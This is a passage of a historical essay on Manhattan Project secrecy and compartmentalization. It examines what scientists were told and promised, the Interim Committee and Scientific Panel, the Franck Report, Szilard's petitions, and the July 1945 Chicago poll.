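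Workers who knew what they were making could still be kept from knowing the plans for it. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what the Met Lab and Los Alamos could tell each other. They allowed only information that would help the work at both places, and they named the people who could exchange it. They excluded anything about production reactors, military weapons or the timing of various developments. A chemist in Chicago could therefore know that plutonium was for a bomb but have no official way to learn what the bomb would be like or when it would be ready. Because Compton was a party to the agreement, it put a barrier between him and his own Chicago staff as well as between the two laboratories. But Szilard, who worked in Chicago, said after the war that "significant matters gradually leak through anyway".

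*Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves's April memorandum to Stimson (Groves, 1945), contains information that people in Chicago lacked. It includes a timetable as well as the remark about Japan. Groves expected to test a plutonium bomb in early July and to be able to drop one every ten days from late August.

Life thought that no more than "a few dozen" people knew the full meaning of the project. That was also a guess, but it is plausible as the number who knew the plans, because the committees that discussed them were small. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), a profile of Goldberg, goes further and claims that only Groves and his secretary, Gene O'Leary, knew the project's scope, and that even the President did not. This can't be right about Roosevelt, who approved the plants. He also had Stimson, Bush and Marshall brief seven congressional leaders in 1944, because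 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year. Most other members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

Even as Vice President, Truman did not know about the bomb, but Stalin did, as Wellerstein points out. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was passing information to Soviet agents, and American counterintelligence learned of the spying there only after the war. It found no German or Japanese espionage against the project. Secrecy seems to have worked well against Germany, the country the scientists feared, but badly against the Soviet Union, which Rotblat remembered Groves naming at dinner.

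### Open physics, closed plans

Los Alamos was the exception to the rule against sharing. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium, where scientists with white badges heard about the project's progress and discussed its main problems. He argued that they could not solve difficult problems without such exchanges. This was a practical argument as well as a matter of academic custom, because one group's result could upset another group's assumptions about the bomb's design.

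Several scientists thought that the wider policy did damage. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the job to working "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress that without compartmentalization, scientists would have realised eighteen months earlier that enough uranium 235 for bombs could be produced. His figure cannot be tested, and he had quarrelled with Groves throughout the war. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the Met Lab, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but thought that it had deprived the project of talent and "precious time".

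Groves could tolerate the colloquium because Los Alamos was isolated and the Army controlled who and what left it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the openness there as contained "inside the fence". The openness was also limited to physics. The colloquium relaxed Groves's rule, but the test was still whether information would help with the work. A scientist could make a good case for hearing about another group's measurements, because they might affect his own, but it would be much harder to argue that he needed the name of a target city to calculate how neutrons behave.

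Some scientists may also have been content not to ask. Feynman recalled Sunday walks with John von Neumann, who told him that "you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". Feynman said the advice had made him a happy man ever since.

### What ignorance cost

Feynman tells a story about a group at Los Alamos that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy different bomb designs would release. The Army had picked bright young men with engineering ability from around the country, put them in barracks and told them nothing. They punched numbers they did not understand and finished three problems in nine months.

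When Feynman took charge, he said that the men first had to know what they were doing. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security office for Feynman to explain the work to them in a lecture. They were excited to learn that they were "fighting a war". They began working at night without supervision and inventing better procedures, and they finished nine problems in three months. By Feynman's figures, that was nine times their earlier rate of one problem every three months.

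Feynman's own account includes other reasons that output rose, although he says that "all that had to be done was to tell them". The previous supervisor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, so almost any attentive replacement would have sped things up. The group also started running two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours. This raises the number of problems finished each month without making any single problem faster. When a colleague wanted one result within about a month, Feynman replied that it was impossible, because each problem took much longer than the monthly output suggested.

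Still, the new method may have been a result of the lecture, since men who understood the calculation were better placed to improve it. Their response to the impossible deadline also suggests this. They put everything else aside, and when they found an error, they noticed that it spread only slowly through the deck. So they ran about ten cards around the error separately while the full deck of fifty kept going, then put the corrections in. When Feynman saw several colours of card in use again and objected, they told him to get out. The lecture had given them both a cause and an understanding of the numbers, and we can't tell from the story which helped more.

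His other story is about safety at Oak Ridge. The staff there kept getting their measurements of uranium 235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to visit to find out why. The Army objected that information from Los Alamos should stay at Los Alamos, but eventually let him go. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they saw no reason not to, he asked, "Won't it explode?"

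The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and thought the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons down and makes them far more effective, so that a much smaller amount in solution can start a reaction. Such a reaction would have released a burst of deadly radiation, which Feynman loosely calls an explosion. According to him, the Army responded to Segrè's visit by saying it should never have let any information through, because now the staff were upset.

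Feynman took the safety calculations to Oak Ridge and found more hazards there, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. The colonel in charge wanted him to tell people what to do without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that they could not follow a set of rules unless they understood how it worked. As Oppenheimer had instructed, he added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plants.

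Feynman told these stories about thirty years later to amuse an audience, and he is the hero of both. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, which supports the setting but not the dialogue. If he is broadly right, Groves was wrong to think that the system always made people more efficient. But in both stories the Army agreed to share information because the workers needed it to do their jobs, which was Groves's own criterion, and nobody learned anything about where the bomb would fall.

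### What Groves gained

Groves wanted more than security from the system. He said it also improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting", and made clear that the project existed to produce a specific product, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity.

Goldberg, who spent years on a biography of Groves, describes him in *Big Science* as a general who had hoped for a combat command and was determined to make a success of the bomb instead. Groves was dismayed to find laboratories that seemed to have no discipline and hardly any security. According to Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, he considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of the project's many components. Isenstein's profile presents Goldberg's view of Groves as "a genius at putting large organizations together" who broke a huge job into manageable pieces and then reassembled them.

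Compartmentalization suited Groves as a manager. Each group worked on its own piece, and he was one of the very few people who could see how the pieces fitted together. It also protected his authority, because scientists who were each cleared for only a fragment of the project would have found it difficult to run it or to challenge those who did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves says that Szilard had wanted to replace Bush and Conant with a committee of scientists, with Szilard as its dominant member. Groves disliked Szilard and may have exaggerated.

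The British similarly complained that the Americans used compartmentalization as "a convenient excuse" for withholding information from an ally, and the dispute took months of negotiation to settle. The policy was already in force when Groves arrived, so none of this shows that he adopted it to gain power. But he did benefit from it, including in decisions about use, because workers who could see only one part of a weapon were badly placed to question a plan for the whole.

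### Withheld purpose and false purpose

The Manhattan Project mostly didn't tell workers the purpose of their work. At the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, however, officials made up a plausible but misleading explanation of the process and the product, and warned employees that they were hearing it only to help them do their jobs. The warning must have made the explanation more convincing, because it made employees feel they were being trusted with a secret. That gave them less reason to keep wondering about the work than workers who were told nothing.

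Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation founded in the 1970s, used false explanations on a much larger scale. It presented itself as a civilian enterprise for medicines and vaccines, but it also worked secretly on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had renounced in a 1972 treaty. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe its layers of cover stories, known as legends, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The outer legend was that the institutes did ordinary civilian research. Staff who saw too much to believe this could be told a second legend, that the secret work was for defence against biological attack. Only people with higher clearance learned that the purpose was offensive. Because defensive work seemed respectable, someone who saw through the civilian story might well have accepted the second legend and looked no further.

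Even workers who knew the real purpose of their work heard something false about the Americans. Ken Alibek, who joined the Soviet programme in 1975 and became Biopreparat's deputy head, describes his recruitment in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). A security officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons, that the United States had signed it too, and that the Americans were lying. Alibek believed him, but President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

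Alibek wrote after defecting to the United States, where he had good reason to present himself as misled, and the officer may have believed what he said. But if the memoir is accurate, Alibek saw a terrible weapon as a necessary response to a supposed American programme, much as scientists at Los Alamos had seen the atomic bomb as a necessary response to a German one. The physicists could follow Germany's collapse in the newspapers, but Alibek had no similar way to check what he had been told. He writes that he changed his mind only at the end of 1991, sixteen years after he was recruited, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme there.

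## What were the atomic scientists promised?

Groves could hide plans from the scientists, but he could not order them to join the project. Most of those he needed were civilians with other jobs, many in war research. When Oppenheimer recruited them in early 1943, he could not tell them the project's purpose or location, but he could offer assurances about how they would work. Two years later, when some of them had begun to worry about how the Army would use the bomb, their superiors assured them that officials in Washington would hear their views and that finishing the weapon would help prevent the next war.

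### Staying out of uniform

Groves wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer at first agreed, but the physicists he approached objected. Bob Seidel, in *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost*, describes a meeting at the Biltmore Hotel in New York on 30 January 1943, where Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, who were working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked Oppenheimer who would have final authority. "It took some time to get it out of him," Bacher recalled, and the answer "horrified" them. They feared friction and low morale, but their main objection was that officers could settle any dispute by giving an order, so the laboratory would lose its scientific autonomy. Oppenheimer warned Conant that physicists would stand together on this, and that some who had already agreed to come might change their minds.

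Groves and Conant set out the compromise in a letter to Oppenheimer on 25 February 1943. It divided the work into two periods. During the first, for experimental studies, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis", under a contract with the University of California. During the second, for large and dangerous experiments, the scientific staff would be commissioned officers. The second period would not begin before 1 January 1944, and no one hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Bacher took the job but submitted his resignation at the same time, effective the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT but served as a consultant. Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists, but only 15 came.

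The second period never began in the form the letter described. Soldiers worked at Los Alamos, but the scientists Oppenheimer had recruited stayed civilians, and Groves never raised the matter again, according to Seidel. *Oppenheimer and Groves*, a chapter of Gosling's history, confirms that militarization did not take place. The scientists therefore got more than the letter had promised. Neither account explains why Groves dropped the plan, but Bacher's resignation letter probably contributed. Bacher headed the Experimental Physics Division, and putting the staff in uniform would have meant losing him in the middle of the work.

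Groves and Conant kept another promise in the same letter less fully. They wrote that through Conant "complete access to the scientific world is guaranteed". That spring Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned over compartmentalization. The National Security Archive's *Military Policy Committee, Minutes of Meetings* show that Groves's supervisors heard about the resignation and "the alleged reasons" for it. In June an agreement limited what Los Alamos and the Met Lab could tell each other. A recruit who read the letter in February would hardly have expected such tight limits, though Groves could have replied that access "through Dr. Conant" had always meant access that Conant controlled.

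The letter also said that Oppenheimer would be guided by the advice of his scientific staff in setting policies, but this covered only the running of the laboratory. The recruits had real bargaining power in early 1943, and the record shows that they used it to protect their independence as researchers. There is no sign that they asked for a say in choosing targets. With Germany as the presumed enemy, few would have seen a need for one.

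### A voice in Washington

By the spring of 1945 scientists at the Met Lab had largely solved the lab's main problems and had time to think about what would follow. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (2002), by the physicist Nina Byers, describes how younger staff organised seminars on the subject despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. They had no recognised way to reach policymakers.

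Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945 with Truman's approval and chaired it himself. Its other members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother) and James Byrnes, who represented the President and would soon be Secretary of State. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes its official task, which was to study wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation. That task did not include deciding whether to use the bomb, although the committee soon gave advice on its use. Arthur Compton later recalled that the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning.

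The museum adds that the Scientific Panel existed partly to appease discontented scientists, and cites the Franck Report and Szilard's petition as examples. Both were written after the Panel first met the committee, so they cannot have prompted the Panel's creation, though earlier complaints may have. Groves later said more bluntly that the purpose of the whole committee was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. He was not a member, and he may have been projecting his own low opinion of committees onto Stimson, but he attended several of the meetings and would have known what his colleagues hoped to gain from them.

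The four scientists of the Panel met the committee for most of the day on 31 May. They could speak about much more than physics. Oppenheimer argued for a free exchange of information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and General Marshall suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. (The Nuclear Museum dates these remarks to 9 May, but they almost certainly belong to this meeting.) *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a guide to the declassified documents, lists the other subjects in the official notes, including the problem of "undesirable scientists". According to the notes, Groves complained of people whose discretion and loyalty he doubted, and the committee agreed that it could not dismiss them until after the bomb had been used, or at least tested.

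The members also discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese. *The Interim Committee Report*, another chapter of Gosling's history, says they did so over lunch, so the details come from people's memories and not from the notes. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* credits Lawrence with the suggestion, but Compton recalled in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that he himself had put it to Stimson. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that a later attack would lose its shock value.

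The committee agreed instead that the best target was an important war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the houses would contain women and children. The next day, without the Panel present, the committee heard from industrialists whose companies had worked on the project. It then recommended bombing Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson reported this to Truman on 6 June.

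### What Compton told Chicago

The committee had also decided what the Panel's four members could say at their laboratories. They could "feel free to tell their people" that the committee existed and had given them "complete freedom to present their views on any phase of the subject". According to the notes, they were also to leave the impression that the government was taking an active interest in the problem. All of this was true, but the permission did not cover the most important thing they had learned, that the committee favoured dropping the bomb on a city without warning.

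On 2 June, Compton asked the Met Lab's senior staff for suggestions that he could take to the Panel's next meeting in mid-June. Accounts differ on how much else he told them. According to a Department of Energy page adapted from Gosling's history, he briefed them on the committee's conclusions, which led them to prepare a "second opinion". Byers, relying on Compton's memoir and a later history, thinks Compton described the committee but left out its support for immediate use of the bomb.

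The staff's own words support Byers. The Franck Report, which several of them finished nine days later, opens with the hope that the committee's creation means the government has recognised the problem, and then offers "some suggestions". People who knew that the committee had already advised an attack would probably have tried to rebut that advice.

Byers doubts that Compton was unaware of the committee's advice, because Compton's brother was a member. Compton's own attendance on 31 May is a stronger reason for doubt. He may have felt bound by the limits the committee had set, and under wartime secrecy rules that is a serious excuse. But his assurance left the people in Chicago believing they were contributing to a decision, when the committee had already given its advice and Stimson was about to take it to the President.

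### The Panel's answer

The Panel met at Los Alamos in mid-June, and on the 16th Oppenheimer signed its two-page reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The reply answers a request for comment on "the initial use of the new weapon", wording that more or less assumes the weapon would be used and leaves open how. Compton's memoir describes the question more narrowly, as whether the Panel could devise a demonstration that would end the war without using the bomb against people.

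The Panel first recommended that, before any attack, the United States tell Britain, Russia, France and China about its progress and invite suggestions on how the weapon could improve international relations. It then reported that its colleagues disagreed about how the weapon should first be used. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others thought military use would save American lives and help prevent future wars. The Panel's four members were closer to the second group. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," they wrote, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

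That is a short but fair summary of what Franck's group wanted, so Compton kept his promise of a hearing, though only minimally. The Panel told the committee that some scientists dissented and why, then advised against their position.

In its last paragraph, Compton and colleagues wrote that as scientists they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised, although they were among the few citizens who had thought about them. This is hard to reconcile with their answer on a demonstration. Physicists could say how large a flash an observer would see over an empty island, but whether that sight would persuade the Japanese government to surrender was a political judgement.

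The advice also came late. By the time Oppenheimer signed it, Truman had had the committee's recommendation for ten days. The committee could still have changed its mind, but on 21 June it confirmed that the Air Forces should use the bomb without warning. The Panel may have had some effect on the decision about whether to tell the Allies about the bomb before using it. On 6 June Stimson and Truman had planned to keep the bomb secret until after the attack and to stall if the Soviets asked about it. According to Gosling, the committee advised Truman on 21 June to mention a new kind of weapon when he met the Allied leaders in Germany in July. He only hinted at it to them. The War Department thus fully followed only the part of the Panel's advice that matched its existing plan.

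### What the Panel did not know

The Panel compared an attack with a demonstration. It did not consider waiting, offering Japan different terms, or relying on a Soviet declaration of war, and its members had little information to judge these alternatives.

On 25 May, six days before the scientists met the committee, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a directive for Operation Olympic, the first stage of the invasion of Japan. The directive appears in the CIA's *Documents: Final Months of WWII*. The landing was due on 1 November, four and a half months after the Panel's report. According to a government survey that Byers quotes, some American commanders and bombing analysts thought in early June that blockade and air attack could force a surrender without a landing. At Yalta in February, the Soviet Union had agreed to join the war against Japan two or three months after Germany's defeat.

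Nothing in the Panel's report suggests that its members knew this timetable. Oppenheimer testified in 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, that they had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because people had told them so. He was defending himself, but the report supports his account. In it, the Panel weighed "the opportunity of saving American lives" against the risk to later negotiations, but did not consider whether something other than the bomb might save those lives.

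Some of the missing information, including finished surrender terms, did not yet exist when the Panel reported on 16 June. In a later note held by the Truman Library, Truman recalled that the invasion plan was approved on 18 June and that he then suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender once the bomb had been tested. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Committee of Three* (1945) show that on 26 June Stimson and the heads of the Navy and State Departments discussed the text of a warning to Japan. Stimson outlined peace terms to Truman on 2 July. But there is no sign that anyone went back to the four scientists with the question once a warning was under discussion, even though a warning bore directly on their claim that there was no alternative.

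### Oppenheimer's case for finishing the bomb

Scientists at Los Alamos heard less about committees and more about the bomb's larger purpose. The best-known discussion took place in the last winter of the war, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the Panel because it comes from what participants remembered decades later.

Robert Wilson, a young physicist from Princeton, put up notices for a meeting on the impact on civilization of "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb. According to accounts in Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, *American Prometheus* (2005), Oppenheimer tried to dissuade Wilson, warning of trouble with the security officers, but then came to the meeting. Wilson remembered about twenty people in a cold building asking why they were still making a bomb when Germany was nearly beaten.

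Oppenheimer replied that the worst outcome would be for the war to end with the bomb still secret, because governments would then build such weapons secretly and fight the next war with them. The countries founding the United Nations were about to meet, and he thought their delegates ought to know about the bomb. He argued that the laboratory therefore had to continue at least until a test. Wilson was convinced and went back to work.

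Contrary to that plan, the founding conference opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 and the delegates signed the Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the first test. Oppenheimer had reason to expect this, since by the end of 1944 Groves was not counting on a usable bomb before late July. Oppenheimer may never have presented the conference as a firm deadline, and people may later have remembered his point as more definite than it was. The Allied leaders did not set the April date until February, at Yalta, which was after some of the dates people have given for Wilson's meeting.

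Oppenheimer's argument also supported a public test better than the destruction of a city, since a test would have told the world about the bomb. But he had given people another reason to continue as their original one was disappearing, and it appealed to the same wish to prevent a catastrophe. In the 1980 documentary *The Day After Trinity*, Wilson said that he could not understand why he had not left when Germany was defeated, and that he knew of nobody who had. Rotblat had left, but he had promised to stay silent.

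### Why Teller did not sign

In July 1945 Szilard sent his petition against using the bomb to colleagues at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. He asked them in the cover letter to give every member of their groups a chance to sign (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and that American scientists could protest without risking their lives or liberty. He hoped to persuade Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian at Los Alamos, but Teller neither signed the petition nor passed it round.

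He gave two different explanations. In a letter to Szilard from early July 1945, he wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience but that Szilard's objections had not convinced him. He did not believe that anyone could outlaw a particular weapon. He thought the best hope was to make people understand that another war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to do that. He added that scientists were not entitled to a voice in how the bomb was used just because they happened to have built it.

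In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), Teller recalled that he had sympathized with the petition and had gone to Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists should not use their prestige to make political pronouncements. Oppenheimer also assured him that the best people in Washington were handling the matter and had information that the scientists lacked.

The letter deserves more weight because Teller wrote it at the time. By 1962 he also had a motive to shift responsibility to Oppenheimer, because he had testified against him at the 1954 hearing and many physicists had not forgiven him. Still, the two versions could be partly reconciled. Teller could have leaned towards Szilard, talked to Oppenheimer, and then written down the views he came away with. His remark about having no special right to a voice is close to what Oppenheimer had signed for the Panel about two weeks earlier. If the conversation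 went as Teller remembered it, Oppenheimer told him to leave the question to Washington while advising Washington on it himself.

### Sincere advisers

Oppenheimer and Compton were not necessarily repeating the Army's views against their own judgement. Compton's opinions are well documented and were consistent. When he forwarded the Franck Report, he objected in a note, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that without wartime use "the world would have no adequate warning" of what another war would bring. In 1946, when he no longer had a bombing to justify in advance, he published an essay proposing a world police force armed with atomic bombs. Byers, who sides with Franck's group, concludes that Compton's political philosophy simply differed from theirs.

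Oppenheimer's sympathies are harder to judge, and Byers does not claim to know them. The Panel's advice to inform Russia went against what Stimson and Truman had just agreed, so its members were not merely supplying the answer their sponsor wanted. After the bombings, the four told Stimson that the nation's safety could not rest mainly on its "scientific or technical prowess" and depended on making future wars impossible. That fits the case Oppenheimer is supposed to have made at Wilson's meeting. But he had worked with the Target Committee since May, so he was helping to plan the attack before anyone asked him whether there was an alternative. In the 1954 hearing (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002), he said "I would have done anything that I was asked to do", provided he thought it technically feasible.

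Both men were entitled to disagree with their colleagues, and the view that only actual use would frighten governments into peace had serious supporters, including Teller. The problem was their double role. The scientists in Chicago were relying on Compton to present their case in Washington, and he thought the case was wrong. He could have told them so on 2 June without revealing any of the committee's secrets, and they could then have asked for someone else to present it.

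## What did the atomic scientists ask for, and who read it?

Some of the scientists did ask for another spokesman, though not because they distrusted Compton. On 6 June 1945, four days after he told the Met Lab's senior staff about the Interim Committee, fifteen scientists wrote to the committee's chairman to suggest adding a chemist, Harold Urey, to its Scientific Panel. On 11 June nineteen others, including Franck, Szilard and Joyce Stearns, then the Met Lab's director, made the same request to Stimson. They wrote that they were "greatly pleased" with the four men already on the Panel. The committee had recommended bombing Japan without warning ten days earlier, but the nineteen evidently thought the Panel's membership still mattered. The Panel kept its four members and added no one. Szilard's papers at the UC San Diego Library include copies of both letters.

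### The Franck Report

On the same day, 11 June, a committee of seven at the Met Lab finished a sixteen-page report on the political consequences of the bomb. James Franck chaired the committee, whose members included Stearns, Seaborg and Szilard. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text, later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) based their argument on the arms race they expected after the war. They wrote that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Russian scientists had understood it by 1940. Other countries might catch up in eight to ten years. A bigger American stockpile would not help much, since an enemy who struck first could destroy the main cities in a single attack. They saw an international agreement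 with effective controls as the only real protection. Without one, they thought the country would have to scatter its cities and industries.

The Franck Report treated the first use of the bomb as a diplomatic question. It argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, nobody would trust it when it later proposed a ban. The report instead proposed a demonstration on "the desert or a barren island", in front of representatives of all the United Nations. It accepted that a sudden attack might save American lives, but argued that the loss of trust might outweigh that benefit. It also doubted that the first bombs would be powerful enough to make Japan give in, although its signatories probably knew no more about Japan's military position than the Panel did.

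The scientists also had an argument for readers who thought an agreement was impossible. If it was, they argued, the race would start as soon as other countries learned that the bomb worked, so the United States should hide it for as long as possible and build up its lead. Even a demonstration might then be a mistake. This argument for secrecy and the one for showing the bomb to the world both count against an early surprise attack.

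The report did not oppose every use of the bomb on Japan, though it is often described as doing so. As Kirstein (2001) points out in *False Dissenters*, Franck's group allowed that after a demonstration the United States might bomb Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. Kirstein complains that Compton omitted this from his covering note, as did George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, when he told Stimson about the report on 26 June. Harrison wrote that the group opposed using the bomb "against any enemy country at this time". His summary was not far off, because to meet the group's conditions the government would have had to stage a demonstration, reveal the project to the public and consult its allies, which it could hardly have done by early August. In any case, Harrison's memorandum came five days after the Interim Committee had confirmed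 its advice to bomb without warning.

At some point a military censor altered the report in ink. The report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than the German rocket bomb, and the censor changed this to a thousand. The censor also toned down a plea not to leave the decision to "military tacticians alone", and blotted out a sentence after the passage explaining that fear of Germany was why the bomb was built so fast. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the report on 1 May 1946, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

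### Szilard's two drafts

Szilard wanted someone to put the moral case directly to the President, having failed to do so himself. Early in 1945 he got a letter of introduction to Roosevelt from Einstein, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could meet him. That spring he took a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). When the project then suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Szilard guessed that a test was near.

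By then Szilard did not expect to prevent the bombing. Howard Gest, who worked at Oak Ridge as a young chemist and later studied the surviving papers, quotes Szilard's recollections in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. According to Gest, Szilard thought the time had come for scientists "to go on record" against using the bomb on Japanese cities.

In the first draft of his petition, dated 3 July, Szilard (1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*) called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He likened American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. He asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this draft.

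The second draft is dated 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico. In it, Szilard (1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*) dropped the line about annihilation and the comparison with Germany. He added a warning that uncontrolled rivalry would put every city in danger, and argued that America's lead carried an "obligation of restraint". He changed the final request most, now asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms for Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

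Kirstein finds the two drafts "strikingly similar". Szilard had already included the condition about surrender terms in the body of the first draft, opposing use of the bomb "at least not unless" the government announced them. He also conceded that a Japanese refusal might call for a "re-examination" of the American position. This undermines Compton's later claim that the first draft demanded outright rejection of the bomb. But Kirstein makes too little of the difference in the endings. The first draft's final request had no exceptions, and the request is the part of a petition that a president acts on.

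Compton and Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, both said that Szilard had to soften the petition because his colleagues would not sign the original. The signatures support this only modestly. The total rose from 59 on the first draft to 70 on the final version, and at least six people listed in Szilard's notes as signers of the first draft are not among the seventy. They may have been away or may have preferred the stronger version.

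Neither draft asked for a demonstration or for a warning that mentioned the bomb. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which promised that Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives. The Japanese government publicly dismissed it two days later. Truman had arguably met the petition's main condition without having read the petition. But the declaration did not say what would happen to the emperor, and some of the petition's signers might not have accepted that these were terms "in detail".

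The signers used nine copies of the petition, so published counts of the signatures vary. Szilard usually gave the number as 67, but the list in the National Archives has 70 names. The signers included Wigner, a leading physicist and a friend of Szilard's, and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's assistant director, as well as many research assistants, a technician, two soldiers and a woman whose job title was "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a physician, signed the petition.

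### Replies from Oak Ridge

Szilard also sent his first draft to Oak Ridge. On 13 July eighteen people at Clinton Laboratories, the research site there, endorsed the draft "in essence" but replaced its last paragraph. They asked Truman to approve the use of the bomb only if Japan had been given a chance to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully, if it had received convincing warnings of a new weapon, and if America's allies shared the responsibility. In *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* (1963), the journalists Knebel and Bailey reported from the project's files that General Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, had also argued for a warning. The eighteen had no way to know this.

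A larger group of Oak Ridge scientists, including Gest, signed a separate petition. They asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power before any unrestricted use, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender. Unlike Szilard, they wanted a demonstration "irrespective of the course of the present conflict", because they hoped world opinion would then help to keep the peace. Gest found 67 signatures in the archives. More people might have signed, but the military authorities stopped the petitioning on the ground that it revealed a usable bomb was close.

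The three petitions together have about 155 signatures, though some people at Oak Ridge may have signed twice. This is a tiny fraction of the project's workforce, but most workers did not know they were making a bomb, so they could not have signed a petition about it. At Los Alamos, where people did know, Teller had decided against circulating Szilard's text. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about it anyway and "thought that was a good idea", but she felt the military had decided long before to use the bomb whatever anyone said.

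Two scientists at Oak Ridge, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition to the laboratory's administration. They wanted the bomb used at once if it could save "even a handful of American lives", and asked whether the men risking their lives in the Pacific were not entitled to the weapons designed for them. They dismissed the moral argument against using the bomb because they considered war itself immoral, and predicted that people would get used to the new weapon as they had to earlier ones. They also accused Szilard of endangering the project's security.

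In a letter to Compton on 16 July, which Kirstein found in the archives, Parker also argued that an impressive victory would help to "tame" Russia. Groves would have agreed with most of this, but there is no sign that he or anyone else in authority prompted it. Parker and Ballantine had read the petition and rejected it, as Teller had, for reasons that many Americans would have shared.

### A poll that both sides could quote

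In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's new director, to find out what the scientists there thought. Daniels (1945) writes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs and asked them to show the sheets to "some of the members" of their groups. Each person read five options and put the number of the one closest to their own view in an envelope. The chiefs then returned the question sheets, which were marked Secret, and Daniels had them destroyed.

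| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an "experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then a new opportunity for surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
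| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but publicly demonstrate how effective they are | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons "as secret as possible" and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

The surviving text dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The poll almost certainly took place on Thursday 12 July. Daniels left out the Patent Division and the Argonne Laboratory (the Met Lab's reactor site outside the city) and estimated that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. Ptak (2008) puts the number eligible at about 250, which would make the turnout 60 percent. That is a good turnout, but the section chiefs chose whom to ask, and the ballot was not quite secret because voters handed their envelopes back to their own chiefs.

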